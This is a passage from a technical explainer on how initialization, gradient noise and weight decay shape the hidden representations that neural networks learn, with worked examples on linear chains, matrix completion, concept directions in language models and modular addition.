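| (0.01, 0.01) | 0 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| (3, 0) | 9 | (3.02, 0.33) | 9.2 |
| (0, 3) | −9 | (0.33, 3.02) | 9.2 |

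With a penalty of λ = 0.01, starting at (3, 0) no longer affects the final weights. The difference between the squared weights falls from 9 to 0.09 in about 2,300 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, and both weights finish near 0.995.

Starting at exactly (0.01, −0.01) is an exception. The conserved quantity is zero, so the weights stay equal and opposite and shrink to zero without fitting the target. Training from (0.01, −0.009) avoids this because the negative weight can pass through zero while the other is still positive. Random initial weights almost never have exactly equal magnitudes, but the example shows that a conserved quantity can prevent training from reaching a solution.

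### Strong directions first

The conservation law concerns where training ends. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out the path it takes. They assumed whitened inputs and initial weights that already line up with the singular vectors of the target map. Each singular direction then behaves like a separate chain. If its two weights are equal and have product u, and the target's singular value is s, then

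du/dt = 2u(s − u).

While u is small, it grows roughly as e^(2st), where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. Growth stops as u approaches s. The full curve, from an initial value u₀, is

u(t) = s·e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/u₀).

The network has learned half of a direction (u = s/2) at time (1/2s)·ln(s/u₀ − 1). It therefore learns directions with large singular values much earlier than those with small ones. The table shows the curve for diag(4, 1, 0.3) when every initial weight is 0.01, so u₀ = 0.0001.

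| Time t | s = 4 | s = 1 | s = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.04 | 0.0006 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

At t = 3 the hidden representation has essentially one dimension, and at t = 8 it has two. Checkpoints saved during training would show the directions appearing one at a time. A latent variable is strong here if it has a large effect on the output, whether or not it matters to people.

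Stopping training at t = 8 removes the third direction almost as completely as an L2 penalty with λ = 0.5 does, but without weakening the other two. However, with complete targets, small initial weights only delay the fitting of weak directions. If training continues, the network will fit the third direction by t = 20, even if it is noise in the training set.

Saxe and colleagues compared the curve with simulations on 32 items, each with 1,000 features generated from a five-level binary tree. Networks with small random weights followed it reasonably well, even though their weights did not start out aligned with the singular vectors. Training pushes the weights for different directions apart until they are perpendicular in the hidden layer. A network with tanh neurons, a smooth nonlinearity, also learned the directions in much the same order, but the researchers warned that this probably depends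 on the task.

Extra layers separate the stages more sharply. Suppose two directions have singular values 1 and 0.5 and both products start at 0.0001. In a two-layer network, the weaker one has reached about 0.01 when the stronger one is half learned. With four balanced layers, the equation becomes du/dt = 4u^1.5(s − u), and the weaker one is still at about 0.0004 at that point. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) found more generally that, with three or more layers, learning one direction at a time depends much less on how small the initial weights are. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025), which extends this line of theory to ReLU networks, also cites earlier evidence that depth biases linear maps towards low rank.

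### Rich and lazy training

Training barely changes the hidden neuron in the chain that starts at (3, 0). The first weight moves from 3 to 3.02, so the hidden activity for any input changes by only 0.6%, and nearly all the learning happens in the output weight. If the first weight were fixed at 3, the final output weight would be 0.333, close to the actual 0.331.

*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) defines lazy training as training in which a model behaves like its linear approximation around the starting point. A two-layer ReLU network trains lazily when its random initial weights have a large variance. Almost any model can also train lazily if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large constant. For example, if the chain's output is multiplied by 10 and the weights start at (1, 0), they end at about (1.005, 0.100), so the hidden neuron is as static as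 before even though the first weight was never large.

The scale of the initial weights also affects which function the network learns when several fit the data. For example, a linear network with two inputs, each with its own hidden neuron, outputs β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, where each β is a product of two weights. Suppose the only training example is x = (2, 1) with target 2, the first-layer weights start at c, and the second-layer weights start at 0. With c = 0.01, gradient flow ends near β = (0.998, 0.005), so the output depends almost entirely on the first input. With c = 10, it gives β = (0.80, 0.40), so the output depends substantially on both inputs.

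*Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) analyses a family of simple linear networks of any depth and shows how the scale of the initial weights controls the transition between the lazy and rich regimes. In the lazy regime, training is equivalent to fitting a linear model on features fixed by the random initial weights, so anyone interpreting such a network would mostly be studying those weights. In the two-input example, the solution reached from small initial weights is easier to interpret, but partly because the architecture gives each input its own neuron.

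Layers can also start at different scales. The gradient for w₁ is proportional to w₂, so a large output weight makes the first layer learn quickly. The chain that starts at (0, 3) has the same final norm as the lazy chain, but its hidden weight grows from 0 to 0.33, and the task entirely determines that value. A hidden representation can therefore be specific to the task even when the weight norm is far from minimal.

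The hidden geometry also depends on which layer starts with large weights. Suppose a very wide linear network learns the map diag(4, 1), and we measure how far a unit change in each input moves the hidden activations. If the first layer starts with large random weights and the second near zero, the two distances stay roughly equal, as they are at the input. If the second layer starts large and the first near zero, their ratio is about 4 to 1, as it is at the output. The ratio is 2 to 1, as in the minimum weight-norm solution, only when both layers start small.

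*Get rich quick* (2024) exactly solves a minimal model of a network whose layers can start at different scales. In linear networks, the hidden features change rapidly only from balanced initial weights, which make all layers learn at similar speeds. In nonlinear networks, initial weights that make the earlier layers learn faster can speed up this change. In the paper's experiments, such initial weights made the early layers of convolutional image networks more interpretable, reduced the number of examples needed to learn hierarchical data, and shortened the delay before generalisation in modular arithmetic. Equal layer scales therefore do not always give nonlinear networks the most interpretable hidden layers.

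### Finding the relevant inputs in a nonlinear network

A weaker conservation law holds for ReLU networks. If a neuron contributes a·max(0, w·x), scaling either a or w by a positive factor scales the contribution by that factor, which implies w·(∂L/∂w) = a(∂L/∂a). Gradient flow therefore conserves ‖w‖² − a² for each neuron. If the initial weights are small, this difference stays small, so each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have nearly equal norms, as they do when an L2 penalty is minimized. But the law does not relate different neurons, so unlike the matrix version, it cannot determine the similarity matrix.

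More is known when the output depends on only a few directions in the input. Mousavi-Hosseini, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks Efficiently Learn Low-Dimensional Representations with SGD*, studied targets of the form

y = g(u₁·x, …, u_k·x) + noise,

where x is a list of d independent Gaussian numbers and k is much smaller than d. For instance, x might have 1,000 entries while y depends on just two weighted sums of them. The function g can be any reasonably smooth function, and the network does not need to have the same form. (Their theorem also allows noise that enters in other ways.)

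The gradient for a first-layer neuron's weights is an average of x times a function that combines the network's error with the neuron's slope. If the inputs are standard Gaussian, then by Stein's lemma this average equals the function's average gradient with respect to x. The function depends on x only through x's projections onto the neurons' weight vectors and the relevant directions u₁, …, u_k, so its gradient is a linear combination of those vectors. Each update therefore adds only a combination of existing weight vectors and relevant directions, and any weight on an irrelevant direction must come from the random initialization.

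A single gradient step can turn a neuron towards a relevant direction. Suppose the target is u·x, with u of length 1, and a ReLU neuron starts with a random weight vector of length 1. In 1,000 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between that vector and u is typically about 0.03. If the network's output starts near zero, the average gradient points along u, because the target varies only in that direction. A step that adds 3u to the weights raises the cosine to about 0.95. If weight decay also halves the old weights during that step, the cosine rises to about 0.99.

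However, the shape of the target matters. For the target (u·x)², the average slope along u is zero because the positive and negative slopes cancel. The first gradient then pulls a ReLU neuron towards u only in proportion to how much the neuron already points that way, which is very little in 1,000 dimensions.

Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues contrast their results with several earlier analyses that take one large gradient step on the first layer and then train only the second. One of these combined the step with a carefully chosen weight decay and needed about d² examples to learn a polynomial that depends on a few directions. Their theorem covers many SGD steps, each on a fresh example. With a large enough weight decay, the average leftover weight per neuron falls roughly as √(d/T) after T examples, so T only has to grow in proportion to d.

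Without weight decay, the leftover weights can persist indefinitely because they can cancel each other out. Suppose two linear neurons both have outgoing weight 1, and their weights on an irrelevant input are +1 and −1. The output does not depend on that input, so neither weight has to change to reduce the data loss. Weight decay shrinks both. Small initial weights also limit the problem, because any leftover weights start out small.

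In one simulation, Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues trained 1,000 ReLU neurons on two-dimensional inputs, with a target that depended on only one direction in the input space. The neurons' weight vectors converged to the line along that direction with weight decay, but not without it. The researchers regard the structure of the gradient as the main cause and weight decay as secondary, because an L2 penalty does not normally push individual directions to zero.

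Lazy training needs far more examples to learn such targets. A ReLU network trained by their procedure can learn an increasing polynomial of u·x from a number of examples roughly proportional to d. Lazy training in effect uses fixed features that treat all input directions alike, and any method that does this needs a number of examples that grows as a power of d, with an exponent that increases with the polynomial's degree.

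The theorem requires Gaussian inputs, a fairly strong penalty and a second layer that stays fixed while the first one trains. It guarantees only that training recovers the space spanned by the relevant directions. With two relevant directions, the first-layer weight matrix is close to one of rank two or less, but individual neurons can point anywhere in the plane. The target must also depend on weighted sums of the inputs, so the result would not apply to a network that has to find a disc's position from the raw image.

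### Concept directions in language models

Interpretability researchers often find that language models, which learn by predicting the next token, represent a concept such as gender as a direction in their hidden representations. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) proposes that gradient descent is part of the reason.

A language model represents each context as a vector f and each possible next token as a vector g. The probability of a token is proportional to the exponential of f·g. Multiplying every g by an invertible matrix A and every f by the inverse of Aᵀ leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the loss does not determine the angles between token vectors, just as it does not determine the hidden geometry of a linear network.

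Jiang and colleagues modeled language as a set of yes-or-no concepts. Each token has a value for every concept, and each context fixes some of the values and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender, so the next word could be "king" or "queen". These two words differ only in gender, as do "man" and "woman". In this model, gender has a linear representation if the difference between the two token vectors points in the same direction for every such pair.

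Parallel differences can be explained without the optimiser. If the odds of male to female are the same whatever the other concepts are, and the model has learned those odds correctly, the differences between male and female representations must be parallel, apart from components that do not affect the odds in contexts that leave gender open. The first condition holds when the concepts are independent, but real concepts rarely are.

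A second explanation is based on gradient descent and relies on tokens that a context rules out. When the context implies male gender, "queen" and "woman" have a probability of zero. The exponential formula can approach zero but never reach it, so training keeps increasing the gap in scores between the ruled-out word and its counterpart. If the context vectors are fixed, the problem is the same for every word pair: separate the male context from the female one under an exponential loss. Gradient descent on this loss is known to converge in direction to the separator with the widest margin. This direction is unique, so the difference vectors for all the pairs become parallel.

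When the context vectors train as well, they align with the token differences. The simplest case has two vectors, p and q, and the loss e^(−p·q). Under gradient flow,

d(p + q)/dt = e^(−p·q)(p + q) and d(p − q)/dt = −e^(−p·q)(p − q).

The sum of the two vectors grows and their difference shrinks, so they end up pointing the same way. They do not have to start small, because they grow without limit. Jiang and colleagues proved alignment for the full set of word pairs, assuming that the initial vectors are perpendicular and equally long, which is approximately true of random vectors in many dimensions.

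They tested the idea by training on synthetic data with three to seven concepts and randomly generated dependencies between them. For a given concept, the average cosines among the token differences, among the context differences, and between the two kinds were all between 0.971 and 0.997. Directions for different concepts were nearly perpendicular, even when the concepts were dependent. The representations remained linear when the training data left out some contexts or concept combinations, and reasonably linear when the vectors had fewer dimensions than concepts.

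The evidence from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 was weaker but consistent with the simulations. The researchers averaged the differences between the representations of French and Spanish versions of the same sentences, and compared this average with token directions for 27 concepts. It was closer to the matching language directions than to unrelated ones, although the cosine similarities were lower than in the simulations.

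The proofs about gradient descent cover only the part of next-token training that separates the two values of one concept. The simulations used the full loss, and Adam gave a similar pattern to SGD, so they do not establish how much of the effect comes from the optimiser rather than the loss. If the explanation is correct, it accounts for why linear probes work and why researchers can find directions that change one concept at a time. It does not predict that any single neuron will represent gender on its own.

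### When low rank and low norm disagree

Jiang and colleagues' vectors grow forever, which suggests that gradient descent need not minimise a norm. For linear networks, however, Gunasekar and colleagues had conjectured in 2017 that gradient descent from a small enough start finds the map with the smallest nuclear norm among those that fit the data, as a weak L2 penalty would. The conservation law does not settle the question, because balanced layers have the smallest weights for the map they compute, but that map may still have a large nuclear norm.

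Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, found a case where low rank and low norm are in direct conflict. A linear network with two inputs and two outputs must learn the matrix

[[?, 1], [1, 0]],

where the question mark is a missing target. Call the network's value there x. If the network fits the other three entries exactly, its singular values multiply to 1 and the nuclear norm is √(x² + 4). The smallest nuclear norm is 2, at x = 0, where both singular values equal 1. At x = 10, the nuclear norm is 10.2 and the singular values are about 10.1 and 0.1, so the matrix is much closer to rank one.

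Razin and Cohen proved that if the layers start exactly balanced, gradient flow never changes the sign of the product's determinant. The determinant equals x times the lower-right entry, minus the product of the other two entries. If it starts positive, x must grow without limit as training brings the lower-right entry towards 0 and the other two towards 1. Every norm of the matrix therefore tends to infinity while the matrix approaches rank one. With the usual random initialization, the determinant starts positive with probability one half, and shrinking the initial weights does not change its sign.

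Standard random initializations near zero are only approximately balanced. In the simulations, the missing entry grew as the loss fell, but each run eventually left the common curve. Greater depth, exact balance, smaller initial weights and smaller learning rates all made the growth more pronounced.

The effect does not require infinite growth. If the lower-right target is 0.01 instead of 0, a positive determinant requires x to be greater than 100, and at exactly 100 the matrix has rank one. The table compares the rank-one solution with the solution that has the smallest nuclear norm.

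| | Smallest nuclear norm | Rank one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing entry x | 0.01 | 100 |
| Sum of squared weights in balanced layers | 4 | 200.02 |
| Hidden lengths of the two unit inputs | 1 and 1 | 10 and 0.1 |
| Angle between them | Nearly 90 degrees | 0 degrees |

Someone interpreting the networks would see two separate variables in the first and only one in the second. A weak L2 penalty favours the first network at its global minimum, but gradient flow from a small balanced start with a positive determinant cannot reach that network. The two mechanisms therefore lead to the same hidden geometry when the targets are complete, but can produce geometries that differ even in their number of dimensions when some targets are missing.

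Razin and Cohen suggested that minimising rank describes gradient descent better than minimising a norm. They also found that gradient descent tends towards low rank in experiments with tensors, which are arrays with more than two indices and correspond to a certain kind of nonlinear network. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) repeats this interpretation and adds a theory of the tensor case.

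Li and colleagues gave a more precise description for matrices of the form UUᵀ. Under some technical assumptions, gradient flow from infinitely small initial weights follows a greedy procedure. It improves a rank-one matrix until it can make no more progress, adds the direction in which the loss falls fastest, improves the resulting rank-two matrix, and continues one rank at a time until the matrix fits the data. This procedure generalises the one-at-a-time learning that Saxe and colleagues described.

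They used this result to construct a counterexample to the nuclear-norm conjecture in which the matrix stays bounded. For a 4-by-4 matrix with six known entries, the smallest possible nuclear norm is 400, which requires a rank-two solution. Gradient flow from tiny weights instead converges to a rank-one solution with a nuclear norm of 20,002.

In *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion*, Bai, Zhao and Zhang (2024) found that the pattern of known entries determines whether training prefers low rank or a different kind of solution. They call the known entries connected if a path of shared rows and columns links every two of them. In their experiments with small matrices, training from small random weights consistently found a lowest-rank solution when the known entries were connected. For a connected 4-by-4 matrix with one missing entry,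 larger initial weights almost always gave rank four, whereas very small ones gave the minimum rank of three.

Even then, the rank is only approximate. *Implicit Bias in Matrix Factorization and its Explicit Realization* (2025) reports that ordinary factorisation of a 100-by-100 matrix of rank three left small extra singular values, while a modified architecture recovered a rank of exactly three. Anyone counting dimensions in an ordinary network therefore has to choose a cut-off for how small a singular value can be and still count.

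When the known entries were disconnected, training generally found neither the lowest rank nor the smallest nuclear norm. The exception was when the entries formed complete, separate blocks, in which case training found the smallest nuclear norm. One of Bai and colleagues' examples is

[[1, ?, 3], [?, 5, ?], [3, ?, 9]].

A single latent variable could explain every known entry, since they all match the rank-one matrix vvᵀ with v = (1, √5, 3). But the 5 shares no row or column with the other known entries, 1, 3, 3 and 9, so the gradients for these two blocks never interact. The network first learns the block with 1, 3, 3 and 9, then learns the 5, and ends with a rank-two matrix.

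## What gradient noise adds

Gradient flow explains how small initial weights bias training, but it leaves out gradient noise. Whether this noise organises the hidden representation depends on which weights it disturbs and whether it continues after the network fits its training data.

### Noise in the inputs and noise in the weights

Braun and colleagues calculated how two kinds of artificial noise affect a two-layer linear network that already fits its data perfectly. The first kind adds independent random numbers with variance σ² to every input, which raises the average loss by

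(σ²/2)‖W₂W₁‖².

Input noise passes through the whole network, so its effect on the output depends only on the product of the two matrices. Tolerance to input noise therefore selects the least-squares solutions, whose hidden representations can be arranged in almost any way.

The second kind adds independent noise to every weight. In the chain with output w₂w₁x, noise e₁ and e₂ in the two weights changes the output by (w₂e₁ + w₁e₂ + e₁e₂)x. If both have mean zero and variance σ², the average squared change is σ²x²(w₁² + w₂² + σ²). A chain that multiplies its input by 4 is therefore least sensitive to this noise when both weights are 2, which also minimises its weight norm.

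When the weights are matrices, suitably scaled noise raises the average loss by a constant plus a multiple of ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖². The solutions that best tolerate weight noise are therefore the minimum representation-norm solutions, which are unique up to a rotation. If the noise has the same variance for all weights, the two terms can have different coefficients, but this changes only the overall scale of the hidden representation.

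For the map diag(4, 1), input noise with σ = 0.1 adds 0.085 to the loss of both the minimum-norm network and the sheared one. But weight noise of the same size adds about 0.05 to the loss of the minimum-norm network and about 0.075 to that of the sheared one.

Braun and colleagues found a similar pattern in ReLU networks trained on MNIST from eight random starts. They altered each network in ways that preserved its function. Input noise did extra damage only when they had added weights on pixels that never vary in the training data. Weight noise did extra damage when they had rescaled neurons, duplicated them or added neurons with no outgoing weights. The extra damage was smallest with duplicated neurons, because the noise in the copies partly averages out.

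### When gradient noise fades

Gradient noise vanishes once the network fits every example exactly, whereas Braun and colleagues' artificial weight noise has the same strength at zero error. Suppose a linear network makes an error e = W₂W₁x − y on one example. The gradient of the squared-error loss is W₂ᵀexᵀ for W₁ and e(W₁x)ᵀ for W₂. Both contain e, so when the error is zero on every example, no batch moves the weights.

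The noise in the two layers is also not independent. In the chain, one SGD step with learning rate η on a single example gives

new (w₁² − w₂²) = (1 − η²e²x²) × old (w₁² − w₂²).

The terms proportional to η cancel because the conservation law of gradient flow holds for each batch's loss as well as the full loss. The remaining term is much smaller, but at ordinary learning rates it always reduces the imbalance between the layers. Gradient noise can therefore move the chain towards its minimum weight-norm solution, but only while there are errors.

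Errors persist if the targets are unpredictable. A language model, for example, cannot predict every next word with certainty, because the same text can continue in many ways. Weight decay can also sustain the noise. For the weights to stop moving, the gradient of every batch would have to cancel the decay exactly. In a fully connected layer, a batch of B examples produces a gradient of rank at most B, so it cannot cancel the decay if the weight matrix has a higher rank. Galanti and Poggio (2022) trace SGD noise to this constraint on rank in *SGD Noise and Implicit Low-Rank Bias in Deep Neural Networks*.

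### Drift along the perfect fits

Suppose the chain learns w₂w₁ = 1 from the input x = 1, and every step adds fresh noise with standard deviation 0.5 to the target. Starting from (3, 0) with a learning rate of 0.01, it learns the product in about 50 steps and reaches weights near (3.02, 0.33). Gradient flow would stop there. With SGD, the difference between the squared weights halves roughly every 27,000 steps. After 200,000 steps, both weights are close to 1, apart from small fluctuations.

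The output stays the same on average during this drift, but the hidden activity shrinks to a third of its earlier size. An L2 penalty of (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²) with λ = 0.00125 would balance the weights at the same rate, but it would also slightly reduce their product.

The perfect fits resemble the floor of a valley whose walls are steeper in some places than others. Noise pushes the weights up the walls, and the gradient that brings them back also points slightly towards the flatter part of the valley. In the chain, the steepness is proportional to w₁² + w₂², so the flattest perfect fit also has the smallest weight norm.

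ReLU networks can drift in a similar way when every update includes random noise. In simulations of an agent moving along a corridor, small networks quickly learned to predict what the agent would see next. Over a much longer period, many hidden neurons became inactive and the others became more informative about the agent's position, while the error stayed nearly constant. Gradient descent without noise produced no such change after convergence. The effect also depended on the kind of noise. Noisy targets made the activity sparser but did not reduce the number of active neurons.

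Recordings from the mouse hippocampus show a similar trend. As mice spend more time in a familiar place, fewer cells respond to their position, but the responding cells become more informative about it. Noisy learning could explain this, although the brain may not follow anything like gradient descent. More informative activity also does not mean that each latent variable has its own neuron. A neuron that is active in only one stretch of the corridor helps to locate the agent, but its activity is not a scaled copy of the agent's position.

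The weights can keep drifting, in no preferred direction, after they reach the flattest solutions. In Braun and colleagues' simulations of random drift, a linear decoder fitted at the start soon stopped working, even though the network's function never changed. A probe fitted to one checkpoint may therefore fail on a later checkpoint that behaves identically.

### The solutions that noise selects in deep linear networks

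The chain has only one hidden neuron, so it cannot show how noise affects angles between hidden representations. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) analyses deep linear networks embedded in larger ones. One fixed invertible matrix before the trainable layers and another after them represent the rest of the larger network. The targets are a linear function of the input plus noise independent of the input, so gradient noise never fades.

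They use an established approximation in which SGD minimises the average loss plus η times the average squared gradient of individual examples. When η is very small and training continues for long enough, this selects the perfect fits with the smallest average squared gradient. For two layers without the fixed matrices, and with target noise ε, that quantity is proportional to

E‖x‖² · E‖W₂ᵀε‖² + E‖ε‖² · E‖W₁x‖²,

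where E denotes an average. If ε is independent and equally strong in every output, this is a weighted sum of ‖W₂‖² and ‖W₁X‖², with the same relative weights that equal-variance weight noise gives in Braun and colleagues' calculation. Persistent target noise therefore leads SGD to the geometry of the minimum representation-norm solutions, up to an overall scale. In this case, gradient noise does act like independent weight noise, even though it disturbs the weights in a different way.

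Ziyin and Chuang's proof covers any number of layers. Multiplying one layer by c and dividing the next by c leaves the function unchanged, but it divides the first layer's gradient by c and multiplies the next layer's by c. If the average squared gradients start as A and B, their sum becomes A/c² + Bc², which is smallest when the two terms are equal. Applying the same argument to every invertible change of the hidden layer determines the solution up to rotation.

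"Proof of a Perfect Platonic Representation Hypothesis" concludes that any two hidden layers have proportional similarity matrices, whether the layers belong to the same network or to two networks with different widths and depths. This holds even if the networks receive different invertible linear transformations of the same inputs. The platonic representation hypothesis is that large models trained on different data converge on similar representations.

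Ziyin and Chuang call the cause entropic by analogy with physics, where an entropic force is one that the energy function alone cannot explain. All the perfect fits have the same loss, so the loss alone cannot explain why training leads to some of them rather than others. The random, finite steps of SGD cause this bias. All these solutions compute the same function, so the bias is not toward simpler functions.

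Weight decay can break the alignment between networks. Suppose two networks must produce the targets (4, 0) and (0, 4). Network A receives the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), while network B receives the second input in different units, as (0, 4). The table compares the lengths of the hidden representations under the two biases, with equal noise in both targets.

| Selection among perfect fits | Lengths in network A | Lengths in network B |
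| --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest weight norm | 2 and 2 | 2 and 4 |
| Smallest average squared gradient | 2 and 2 | 3.4 and 3.4 |

With gradient noise, the two networks have the same geometry apart from scale, but with weight decay, network B's geometry depends on the units of its input. Weight decay balances the norms of adjacent layers, whereas gradient noise balances the sizes of their gradients, and a network generally cannot have both balanced at once. Gradient flow balances neither, so the geometry depends on the initial weights.

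A geometry shared by many networks may still misrepresent the latent variables. Suppose a network has to output two uncorrelated variables of equal variance, and the target noise has a standard deviation of 0.9 for the first variable and 0.1 for the second. The average squared gradient is then smallest when the hidden signal for the first variable is three times as large as the signal for the second. A smaller output weight for the noisier variable reduces the gradient noise that reaches the first layer, but the hidden signal has to be larger to compensate. Someone interpreting the network could mistake this larger signal for a sign that the variable is important.

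The theorem also requires the target noise to be independent of the input, and Ziyin and Chuang note that the alignment fails when the remaining errors depend on the input. It can also fail if training stops at a suboptimal point, or if the shared solution is too steep for SGD to stay there at the given learning rate. They report that experiments confirmed perfect alignment in deep linear networks, but that real models score only about 0.2 on a similarity measure where 1 is perfect alignment.

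### Small batches and the memory of weight decay

Gradient noise and weight decay may also act together to lower the rank of weight matrices. *SGD with Weight Decay Secretly Minimizes the Ranks of Your Neural Networks* (Galanti, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a mechanism based on the rank of each update. An earlier version, *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization* (Galanti, Gupte and colleagues, 2022), gives the full argument.

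In a fully connected layer, each example's gradient has rank at most 1, so the gradient G of a batch of B examples has rank at most B. With a penalty of λ‖W‖², each step first multiplies W by 1 − 2ηλ and then subtracts ηG. Going back n steps from step T, the weight matrix is

W_T = (1 − 2ηλ)ⁿ W_{T−n} − η × (weighted sum of the last n batch gradients).

The sum has rank at most nB. The older part can have any rank, but it shrinks exponentially as n grows. If the norm of W changes very little from one step to the next late in training, then W eventually lies within a fraction ε of its own norm from a matrix of rank at most

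B ln(2/ε) / (2ηλ).

The bound does not depend on the data, the initial weights or the layer's width. The table gives its value for common settings, for the same settings with one example per batch, and for a network with hidden layers of 10,000 neurons that Galanti and colleagues trained.

| Setting | B | η | λ | ε | Bound on rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common values | 128 | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.1 | 3.8 million |
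| One example per batch | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.1 | 30,000 |
| Very wide network | 6 | 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.3 | 7,100 |

At common settings, the bound is thousands of times larger than the width of a 1,000-neuron layer, so it does not restrict the rank. It falls below the layer width in the very wide network, but only with a tolerance of 30%. Even for a 10,000-by-10,000 matrix of independent random numbers, the best approximation of rank 7,100 is within that tolerance, since it differs from the matrix by about 14% of the matrix's norm.

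Stronger decay lowers the bound but can destroy what the network has learned. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* reports experiments in which too much weight decay made the weight norms collapse completely.

The bound is even weaker for layers that apply the same weights several times to each example. *the secret low rank bias of regularized sgd* (2026), an online explanation of the argument, gives convolutions and attention as examples. An attention layer's query matrix acts on every token, so one 1,000-token text can produce a gradient of rank up to 1,000.

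Although the upper bound is loose, the effect could still be real, and Galanti and colleagues' experiments agree with the predicted direction. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs and measured rank by counting the singular values larger than a thousandth of the largest one. Smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay all lowered the average rank. They found similar trends in other architectures, including a small vision transformer, and in a test with momentum. Without weight decay, batch size had little effect on rank, and they conclude that weight decay is essential for this low-rank bias.

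These experiments do not isolate gradient noise, though. With a fixed number of epochs, halving the batch size doubles the number of steps, and every step applies weight decay, so smaller batches increased total decay as well as noise. *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* shows that, at stationary points of training, an L2 penalty can lower the rank by itself. A cleaner test would compare small-batch and full-batch training with the same total decay.

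The singular values also suggest a smaller effect than the average ranks do. In most layers they split into a group of large values and a group of small ones, and the number in each group hardly depended on batch size. Smaller batches made the large values larger and the small ones smaller. Part of the drop in measured rank may therefore come from small values falling below the cut-off, with no change in the number of large ones. Networks with lower ranks had only slightly better test accuracy.

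### Noise that expands and decay that contracts

The rank of a weight matrix doesn't show which directions the hidden activity uses. Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, study this by treating gradient noise and weight decay as opposing influences on the activity. Suppose weight decay shrinks the activity along some hidden direction by a fraction ηγ per step, while gradient noise adds a random change of typical size ηzg. Here z is the average squared length of the layer's input, and g is the typical size of the loss gradient along that direction. If nothing else changes the activity, its variance settles at

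ηz²g² / (2γ).

Hidden-layer activity varies most along the directions that affect the loss most. A direction with no effect on the loss receives no gradient noise, so weight decay eventually removes it. This could help recover the right dimension, because the hidden layer would lose any variation irrelevant to the task.

The full theory also includes the average gradient, which can add to either influence. Ziyin and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the matrix of average products between hidden activities becomes proportional to the corresponding matrix for their gradients, and also to WWᵀ. The proof requires the average weight update to be zero and the average of WWᵀ to have stopped changing. These conditions are hard to meet together with small batches, because the updates keep fluctuating. They give this as a main reason why the relations fail in practice, especially in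 early layers.

In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the correlations between the activity and gradient matrices in the last two layers passed 0.7 early in training and continued to rise. They also matched fairly well in a 100-million-parameter transformer, better than the activity matrices of different attention heads matched each other.

Stronger weight decay always improved the match between a layer's activity and its gradients in fully connected networks. Larger batches, which reduce gradient noise, worsened the match in early layers but improved it in later ones, so the effect of noise depends on the layer. These results do not conflict with Ziyin and Chuang's claim that weight decay breaks alignment, because that claim is about the geometry of different networks, not activity and gradients within one layer. The match is not evidence about individual neurons, because rotating the activity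 and gradients together leaves it unchanged.

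## Modular addition as a test case for weight decay

Modular addition makes it easier to separate the effects of weight decay from those of gradient noise, which is hard to do in experiments with small batches. Researchers often train on the full dataset at every step, which removes gradient noise, and they can work out the trained network's algorithm almost completely.

The task is to predict (a + b) mod p, the remainder after dividing a + b by a prime number p. If p = 7, the answer for 5 and 4 is 2. The network receives each number as a one-hot vector, a list of p entries with a 1 in the number's position and 0 everywhere else. It then scores every possible answer c. One-hot vectors are all equally far apart, so the network has to learn from examples that 5 comes after 4.

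In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on small datasets generated by rules of this kind. Test accuracy could rise from chance to perfect long after training accuracy had reached 100%. They called this delayed generalisation "grokking" and found that it took more training on smaller datasets.

### The algorithm in a small transformer

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a trained one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons does the task. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 pairs for p = 113. They used full-batch AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, so the decay shrank every weight by 0.1% per step. The network soon fitted the training pairs, but test accuracy approached 100% only after about 10,000 steps.

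The network represents numbers as angles. At frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/p, which the network stores as a cosine and a sine. The later layers multiply these values to get the cosine and sine of the sum of two angles:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.

The output layer then gives each answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which is highest when c is the correct remainder.

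For p = 7, k = 1, a = 5 and b = 4, the angles are about 257 and 206 degrees. They add up to 463 degrees, which is the same direction as 103 degrees, the angle for 2. The table shows the scores at this frequency and the other two.

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
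| k = 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

At each frequency, 2 scores highest, but only slightly above the next-best answers. Adding the scores across frequencies widens the gap because different wrong answers score nearly as high at each frequency. This matters more for large p. For p = 113, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at k = 14 but −0.99 at k = 35.

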